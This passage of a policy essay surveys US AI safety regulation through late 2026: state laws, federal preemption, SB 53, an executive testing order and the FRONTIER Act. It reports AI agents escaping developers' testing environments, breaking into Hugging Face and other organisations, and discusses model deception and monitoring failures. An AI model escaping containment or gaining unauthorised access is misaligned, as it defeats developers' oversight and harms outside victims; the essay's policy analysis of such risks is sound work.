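New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it. When the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made him its first target.

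Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. They dropped the ban on risky releases, limited the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies face much the same duties in three large states, so they have less reason to fight any one of the laws.

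Colorado, unlike California, signed a broad law first and tried to repair it afterwards. Its 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and had more in common with the EU's high-risk list than with SB 1047. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May but said he had reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had applied to anyone, they replaced it with a narrower one, due to start in January 2027, that mainly requires companies to notify people about automated decisions and explain unfavourable ones. Newsom's veto set California back a year, but the state still had a rule in force before Colorado did. Colorado's long delay gave companies time to prepare, but it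 also gave opponents repeated chances to change the law before anyone had benefited from it.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The states' laws also faced a threat from Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents replied that Congress was proposing to remove the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones.

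On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates support for state regulation, just as the near-unanimous vote for Sarbanes-Oxley hid a good deal of disagreement. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a compromise, a five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety, but Blackburn abandoned it the night before the vote. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, senators who favoured it had nothing to gain by defending it in public, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

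Republican leaders tried again within five months, this time through the annual defence bill. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) records that 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose the plan in November. Congress left it out of the bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and federal agencies to look for ways to withhold funding from states that had them. It criticised Colorado's law by name.

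An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress can preempt one, and the Justice Department has to win in court before it can stop a state from enforcing its law. The order could still discourage legislators and give companies a reason to delay compliance. SB 53 has some protection because it lets California accept a report made under an equivalent federal system in place of a state report, so companies don't have to report twice. This provision doesn't help if Congress preempts state laws without creating an equivalent system, and several federal bills in 2026 again included preemption.

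### SB 53 in its first year

The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have published frameworks. In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first prominent complaint about one, accusing OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its framework had been unclear on this point. The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, because a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely and then argue about what they mean.

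Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 keeps the reports confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it is aimed at subverting the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was injured, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack.

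SB 1047's definition required no injury. It covered a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The attack would probably have qualified, although a lawyer could dispute whether it demonstrably increased that risk. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company can't shut down an attack it doesn't know about. The yearly audit might have been more useful, if an auditor had noticed that the company was monitoring its tests poorly.

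Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August. In late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The head of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta probably chose them partly because SB 53 provides only for fines, while the older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct. SB 1047 would also have allowed such orders.

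Private groups have also turned to California's older Unfair Competition Law, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

SB 53 does not appear to have faced a serious court challenge. Musk's company xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what data they train on. xAI argues that the law destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less exposed to that argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

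The incidents also led Newsom to revisit some of the ideas he had vetoed. In September he signed two laws that set standards for independent organisations and auditors that check AI systems. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), he then asked for advice on a "kill switch", on placing independent inspectors inside AI companies and on widening the definition of reportable incidents to include the recent ones. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm, which a safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic that month had increased.

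The resulting proposals go further than SB 1047 in several respects. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors without human input. The legislature would have to enact these proposals, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so much of the decision will fall to the next governor.

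SB 53's drafters had hoped for a calmer way to correct the law. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, describes the law as an answer to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 was supposed to produce the evidence for better rules. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the working group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report isn't a detached assessment, but it concedes that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In 2026 the public evidence came mainly from a victim of an attack, journalists and the companies' own disclosures. The governor ordered a review of the law more than three months before its first annual reports were due.

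## American federal policy after the AI security incidents of 2026

Congress can override California's rules on frontier models. At the start of 2026, the United States had no federal law on the safety of such models. In March, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update reported. Over the following months, a model with unusual hacking abilities appeared, AI agents carried out several break-ins, and a researcher publicly resigned. By September, leading senators from both parties were discussing a federal power to block the release of dangerous models. But in early December, the only new federal safety measure for frontier models was voluntary.

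### From a new model to the midterm elections

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users only. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model could find complex flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to launch an attack. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of such flaws. Like ChatGPT in Europe, Mythos became a focusing event without causing a disaster.

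President Trump planned to sign an executive order on the security of such models on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects". He signed on 2 June. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The calls changed very little if that draft was the version Trump had refused to sign the day before, but they may have changed a lot if his staff had already cut it down.

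In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that summer an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Lawmakers could now point to real break-ins by AI agents. The White House finished its testing framework at the start of August but did not publish it.

In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident. The same month, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders, calling the incidents "warning shots" and urging Congress to act before a true catastrophe (quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

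Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, described AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) judged that AI was rarely the main issue, but that the election result could be a turning point for the industry.

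Technology companies lost about $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the vote. Investors may have expected stricter rules, but they were also worried about how companies would pay for their data centres, so the fall is a poor guide to what Congress will do.

### The June order and the August tests

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director consults other officials and uses classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer may also help choose which partners get it early so that they can fix their own systems. The order expressly does not authorise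 any compulsory licence or approval.

Testing what a model can do would catch a small model with dangerous abilities, which the compute thresholds in the EU and California could miss. Keeping the tests secret also has a purpose, since published tests could help attackers or let companies train their models to get a particular result. But secrecy makes the rule hard for outsiders to correct. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public or consulting anyone.

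The agencies had 60 days to write the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing what to do next. They worked much faster than the agencies that had to carry out Dodd-Frank, but their task was also much easier, because nobody had to comply with the result.

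The order would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It focuses on the weeks before a release, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests. Developers can consult the government about models they are still building, but the order sets no standard for containing those models. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, but it is unclear whether that phrase covers a company whose agent escapes.

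The order is weak as a lasting rule because companies can decline to take part and any president can revoke it. It covers only hacking, while the state laws also cover biological weapons and loss of control. Its main benefit may be that officials gain experience testing the best models, which they would need under any stricter law.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Two days after Trump signed, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework, as under California's SB 53, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said the draft also contained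 standards for audits and whistleblower protection.

In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition to this bargain from industry, labour and civil society groups. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the preemption a "non-starter". Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum standard in state law into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but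 thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The draft's three-year limit on preemption deserved more credit than it received. John Coffee feared that sunset clauses would help an industry get rid of a law, but many AI companies wanted preemption. They would have had to win another vote to keep it, because the states would have regained their powers if Congress did nothing.

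### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin linked the bill to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". The sponsors had published their first draft seven weeks earlier, so the incident gave them a new argument for an existing plan. They also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, though they may have decided to do so before hearing of the attack.

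The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three groups, each with all the duties of the group before it:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large developer must also follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it has done so. A developer is large if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.
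- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This body judges, at least every six months, whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

The spending tests would cover a company that has raised billions but sells very little, which SB 53's revenue test would exempt from that law's heaviest duties. The third group's duties also set a minimum level of safety, the lack of which is SB 53's largest gap.

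#### How safe is safe enough?

Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were above 10%, it would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell 4% from 11%, so the result would depend largely on the verifier's judgement.

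The test can also permit an underreaction even when the numbers are right. Suppose a further safeguard would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of disaster from 4% to 2%. It would save $20 billion on average, but the model passes the test without it. Regulators could close this gap when they set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, because the bill gives them some freedom over what to include.

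Companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as Enron did with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. To avoid the same conflict of interest, the bill requires verifiers to prove they are independent of the industry and Congress's auditors to report on that independence every year. But it also makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, which leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness. Few organisations might accept the work without this immunity, because one mistake could bankrupt them.

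Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government do the checking at first, because there is no market for independent checking yet. That would avoid the conflict of interest, though the government would need to hire people whom AI companies pay very well. It would also avoid a weakness in the bill's timetable. The bill requires very large developers to have a verifier starting one year after the government licenses the first one able to take on the work, but it sets no deadline for that first licence. An administration that disliked the rule could delay it by putting off the licence, much as regulators never finished the limits on bankers' pay.

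#### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, but it would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings based on the facts at that time. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Anyone who violated an order that bound them could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

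These deadlines apply Roberta Romano's idea of a sunset to a single decision rather than to the whole law. An official acting in a panic could stop a company for six weeks, but would need evidence to continue. The protection is imperfect because a company could not go to court until the order became final, except to bring constitutional claims. The bill also bars federal officials, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would prevent improvised bans, but could leave the government with no lawful response to a danger outside the bill's definition.

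#### Would the bill have covered the summer's incidents?

The bill's reporting rules are better than SB 53's. Any loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, even if no one is killed or injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of learning about it. Members of the public could also report incidents, so Hugging Face would not have had to wait for OpenAI. Officials would have to review every report from a company but could ignore reports from the public, which seems wrong given that the victim noticed this attack first.

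It is much less likely that the Secretary could have issued an emergency order. Breaking into one company does not by itself threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could foreseeably do something far worse.

#### Revision and state laws

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and review the requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, which makes the bill easier to correct than SB 53. However, the Under Secretary would review the size thresholds every two years and could only raise them, while the European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

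Developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations this year would take 8 × 10²⁵ next year and fall below the threshold, though it would be just as dangerous. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, because officials can only loosen the rule. This makes the rule badly suited to a technology that may turn out to be more dangerous than they expected.

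The new bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it has no end date. It would bar states from imposing their own disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of the preemption. The bill's text is less clear, since it forbids "new substantive obligations" and a state could argue that an existing law is not new. California's law on companion chatbots would largely survive, because the bill leaves states free to protect children. Attorney General Rob Bonta's case against OpenAI probably would too, because it relies on laws that do not single out AI. Much of what Governor Newsom proposed in November would not survive.

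The bill could also temporarily leave large companies with fewer duties than they have now. It sets no delay for the preemption, which would apparently begin as soon as the president signed the bill. Companies would not need a federal safety framework or an audit for a year, and officials would have six months to set up a way of reporting incidents.

Even so, some safety groups preferred the new bill. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and its audits. AVERI has an interest in audits, but it describes the change accurately.

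### The Senate draft and the House plans of November

Meanwhile, senators were discussing a bill closer to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

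Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz had tried in 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI without putting any federal safety rule in their place, so his participation shows how far the debate had moved. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

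Who tests the models could determine whether the power to block a release has any practical effect. Officials who have to rely on a company's own tests will seldom have grounds to overrule it. To run the tests themselves, they need staff, computing power and early access to models, and a shortage of any of these could delay safe products as well as dangerous ones.

House plans that emerged in November would instead keep state laws that are stronger than the federal standard. This protects against a backlash in Washington, because California's and New York's laws would remain in place if the federal standard were weakened. But Congress could not use the law to remove a badly designed state rule, and companies would still have to follow several sets of requirements. President Trump, who wants states to have less power over AI, would have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override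 his veto.

| | June executive order | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Director of the NSA | An Under Secretary of Commerce; the Secretary for emergency orders | Still under discussion in September |
| Evidence | Classified tests of hacking ability | Companies' reports, audits and private verifiers | Safety tests, with no agreement on who runs them |
| Power to stop a model | None | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophe | Could block a release |
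| Ways to correct it | Agencies change the tests privately | Yearly review of framework rules; size thresholds can only rise | Courts could overturn a decision to block |
| State laws | Unaffected | Overrides frontier safety laws, with no end date | Overrides state AI laws |
| Early December 2026 | In force, but voluntary | Not passed | Not passed |

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely after the elections.

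### Did public concern follow the evidence?

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It was still 50% in 2025, although models had improved enormously since 2023. One memorable product seems to have affected opinion more than two years of technical progress did. But the question is broad, so someone worried about jobs would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

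The timing of public attention in 2026 also suggests that people respond more to stories than to test results. Mythos showed a jump in ability in April, and the summer break-ins showed that companies could lose control of their agents. But according to the AI Safety Newsletter, whose publisher campaigns on these risks, it was Coxon's resignation in September that caused public attention to surge.

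Coxon's resignation is some evidence, since Coxon worked inside Anthropic and may have seen things that outsiders had not, but it is not a test result. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but considered current models low-risk. These judgements are compatible because the first mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet. A reader who sees only the extinction estimate could easily think it describes today's chatbots.

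The summer's incidents made it reasonable to become much more worried about containment. Suppose someone initially thought a leading company's annual chance of losing control of an agent in this way was equally likely to be 5% or 50%. One such escape should raise their confidence in the higher figure to 91%. A second, at a different company, should raise it to 99% if the two events were independent. But neither escape caused anything like the disasters in the bills, and the incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely those disasters are.

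In October, METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not sure that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

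On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. They succeeded in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until Mythos did in April.

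The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test measured what the models could do when given the task, not whether they would try it unprompted. METR and the institute examined models from different companies.

Still, if the risk is low mainly because models lack ability, that finding becomes less reassuring as ability grows, and the institute found that one important ability had grown very quickly. The public was therefore roughly right to become more concerned in 2026, but its reasons did not closely match the best evidence. Much of the election debate was about electricity bills and jobs, which are real issues but have little to do with whether an agent can escape its developer.

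### Campaigners and companies as availability entrepreneurs

Both sides of the federal debate chose which events to publicise and how to describe them. In early June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". The draft she and Obernolte published that week would preempt state laws only on the development of models, and only for three years. The slogan made the preemption sound much broader, although the group argued that courts might interpret it broadly.

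Industry groups did the same with a different danger. In its *Response to WH Executive Order*, the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, called on Congress to end "the conflicting patchwork of state AI laws". Trump's order was about hacking and did not change state laws. People can easily picture a company struggling with fifty sets of rules, but only a few states had passed frontier safety laws, and their requirements were similar.

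AI companies have mixed motives when they raise the alarm, because a warning that a model can find thousands of software flaws also advertises the model. The UK institute's April result for Mythos suggests that this warning had substance. Politicians also have mixed motives. Sponsors from both parties used the July attack to promote a bill they had largely designed beforehand.

Transformer found that the campaign groups backed by the industry did poorly in the elections and those favouring safety rules did well, but it did not think AI had decided many races. These results are weak evidence of what voters want, because the Democrats did well everywhere. They may still influence members of Congress, who had reason to fear the industry's money after its attack on Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's safety bill.

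### Another technology panic?

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) predicted that alarm about AI would follow a "panic cycle". In this cycle, people at first trust a new technology. Alarm then rises as campaigners, journalists and politicians repeat one another's fears, and subsides as people become familiar with the product. The paper concluded that legislators should not make rules when alarm is near its peak. The centre belongs to a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, but its prediction can still be checked.

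Some of it has come true. For example, fears about election deepfakes faded after 2024. The events of autumn 2026 also look partly like a panic. Attention rose most after a resignation, and the next month METR's best guess was that the models it reviewed posed little risk of catastrophe.

The predicted general decline in concern has not happened. Three years after the forecast, hundreds of millions of people used AI every week, so familiarity alone should have calmed them by now. The forecast is hard to test because it gave no date for the decline, and a defender could say that 2026 began a new cycle, about agents instead of chatbots. If every new product can restart the cycle, continuing concern could never count as evidence against the forecast.

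The opposite view is that a risk the government had neglected is finally getting attention. This view has some support, since agents did break into other organisations, no federal law required anyone to report it, and the independent evaluators who looked most closely doubted they could detect a serious problem. But the harm so far has been limited, and it is easy to treat any incident as the first sign of something much larger.

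The evidence on hacking now favours the second view, because a capability that OpenAI's models recently lacked is now cheap and reliable in tests. There is much less evidence either way on extinction. Better tests could narrow the disagreement. The case that this was a panic will strengthen if models fail against networks with active defenders, or if reviewers find that safeguards keep the risk low even as abilities grow. More escapes from companies that had already tightened their controls would count heavily against it.

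## What separates rules that lasted from rules that did not

The seven cases produced ten main rules or groups of rules. The table compares them as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger, and time until adoption | Evidence at adoption | Main instrument | Who can revise it | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund (1980) | Love Canal; 2 years | Pollution clear, illness disputed | Cleanup of the worst waste sites | Congress; the EPA ranks sites | In force, but its taxes lapsed for over 25 years |
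| Dutch legionella rules (2000) | Flower show outbreak; about 1 year | Source clear, value of wider rules unknown | Control plans for shared water systems | The government | Government narrowed them in 2004 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (2002) | Enron, 8 months; WorldCom, 5 weeks | Fraud clear, remedies untested | Oversight of auditors; checks on company controls | Congress; the board and the SEC | In force, with growing exemptions |
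| Dodd-Frank (2010) | 2008 crash; 22 months | Official inquiry unfinished | Stricter supervision of large banks | Congress; several agencies | Congress raised the size threshold; the pay rules never took effect |
| FCC ruling on cloned voices (2024) | Fake Biden calls; 18 days | Inquiry already open | New reading of a 1991 law | The FCC, by a vote | In force, with uneven enforcement |
| California election deepfake laws (2024) | Fake Biden calls; 8 months | Little on actual effects | Bans and removal duties | Legislature | A judge struck both down in 2025 |
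| California SB 243 (2025) | Teenager's suicide; 20 months | Chat records, few controlled studies | Notices and crisis procedures | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | None for the draft; ChatGPT for the model rules, about 1 year to a deal | Little on harm | Duties by type of use, and for large models | Parliament and Council; the Commission for some details | Model rules on time, high-risk rules late |
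| California SB 53 (2025) | No single event; about 20 months after SB 1047's introduction | Forecasts and early tests | Published safety frameworks | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal testing order (2026) | Claude Mythos Preview; 2 months | Strong evidence of hacking ability | Voluntary tests before release | Agencies; the president | In force, but voluntary |

### Four patterns and their exceptions

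How quickly a rule was made explains little about whether it lasted. The FCC's ruling took 18 days and still stands. Congress has rolled back more of Dodd-Frank, which took nearly two years, than of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which passed much faster.

Rules that reuse existing powers take effect quickly and leave opponents no new statute to attack. The FCC's ruling and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT both relied on existing powers. The audit oversight board is the clearest exception to this pattern, because Congress created it from scratch and it is still operating 24 years later. Existing powers also do not guarantee that regulators can collect penalties, as the unpaid fine for the Biden calls shows.

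Narrow duties have also tended to do better than broad ones. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 after rejecting more demanding bills on the same subjects, and the Dutch government kept its legionella rules for hospitals and hotels when it dropped the strictest duties elsewhere. But AB 2839, California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes, failed in court partly because it covered only a few subjects. Low compliance costs therefore seem to protect a rule more than a narrow subject does.

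Regulators can sometimes save a rule by adjusting it. The oversight board made the Sarbanes-Oxley audit cheaper before Congress lost patience with it, and the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Under Dodd-Frank, however, the Federal Reserve used much of its discretion after 2018 to relax the standards.

A group that gains from a rule can defend it after the public loses interest, as accounting firms now defend the Sarbanes-Oxley audit. Families living near more than a thousand waste sites had an obvious stake in the Superfund taxes, but Congress still let the taxes lapse. Accountants have been more effective, probably because they are organised and know exactly how much they would lose.

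These patterns are guesses to test on other cases, because it is easy to find a pattern in ten rules by chance. Suppose five of the ten rules lasted, and each of six features appeared in a random five of the ten. Any one feature would appear in at least four of the five lasting rules about 10% of the time, and at least one of the six would do so about 48% of the time.

Six of the ten rules are also too new to judge, as they date from 2024 or later. Congress did not raise Dodd-Frank's size threshold until eight years after it passed the law, so SB 53's 11 months in force are little evidence of whether it will last.

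### The incidents that led to nothing

A larger problem is selection bias. Love Canal and Enron are famous partly because major laws followed them. The table omits incidents that led to no new rules and most rules that officials made without a scare.

It is hard to tell what causes a law by studying only the disasters that led to one. Suppose nine out of ten of those disasters came with shocking pictures. If the same share of disasters that led to no law did too, we would have no reason to think the pictures caused the laws.

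Academic research has much the same gap. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Shock*, assembled ten case studies of how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, the editors say they deliberately chose crises that were followed by rule changes, to study how regulation changes, not whether it does. They add that people repeat the claim that crises produce regulation far more often than they test it.

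Some crises may not have led to significant changes in regulation, including mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. Regulation can also come without a preceding crisis, as when Congress created a programme to reduce acid rain in 1990.

Their main finding is that responses vary widely. Some are cosmetic and hide that nothing has changed. Others tighten standards, require disclosure or reorganise the agencies in charge. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a set of conference slides by one of the editors, suggests that the response depends partly on features of the crisis, such as whether it had an identifiable victim or villain, how surprising it was and how close to home it seemed. It also notes that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society, because people there are less used to accidents. If so, outrage after an event could rise even as the danger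 falls.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who contributed to the book, separates the attention that a disaster brings to a problem from what officials learn from it. The Dutch legionella outbreak got the government's attention, but only part of the resulting change in policy followed from what had gone wrong.

To correct for hand-picked cases, researchers need to start with a list of incidents, as Remco Roos did in the Netherlands. The nearest equivalent for AI is *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examines 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the news.

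Since the database's editors began recording public acknowledgements in 2023, the companies or people responsible have acknowledged only 5.8% of new incidents. A known culprit did not make a response more likely, and many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. Deepfakes by unknown makers prompted the strongest demand for new laws, possibly because victims who have nobody to sue turn to legislators. The chatbot cases are an exception, because California passed a law even though the families knew which companies to blame.

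Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individual users. They warn that the database is a biased sample because incidents usually have to make the news to be included. It also records demands for laws more reliably than the laws themselves, so it cannot show what share of AI incidents lead to regulation.

### When is a response out of proportion?

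Even with a complete list of incidents, we would still have to decide which responses were mistakes. Moshe Maor, a political scientist who studies disproportionate policy, tried to account for both measurable effects and public opinion. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, quotes Maor's definition of overreaction as policies that impose real or perceived costs on society without producing real or perceived benefits. The definition is hard to apply to a popular policy that does measurable harm, because the policy has real costs but people also believe it benefits them.

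Meyer thinks researchers should assess the facts themselves instead of relying on what the public or politicians believe, and should judge officials by what they could have known at the time. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, for example, the World Health Organization correctly predicted how widely the virus would spread. But it did not recognise and announce early enough that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted.

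He compared six cases of both kinds, including the attacks of September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and suggested three causes that could lead to either mistake:

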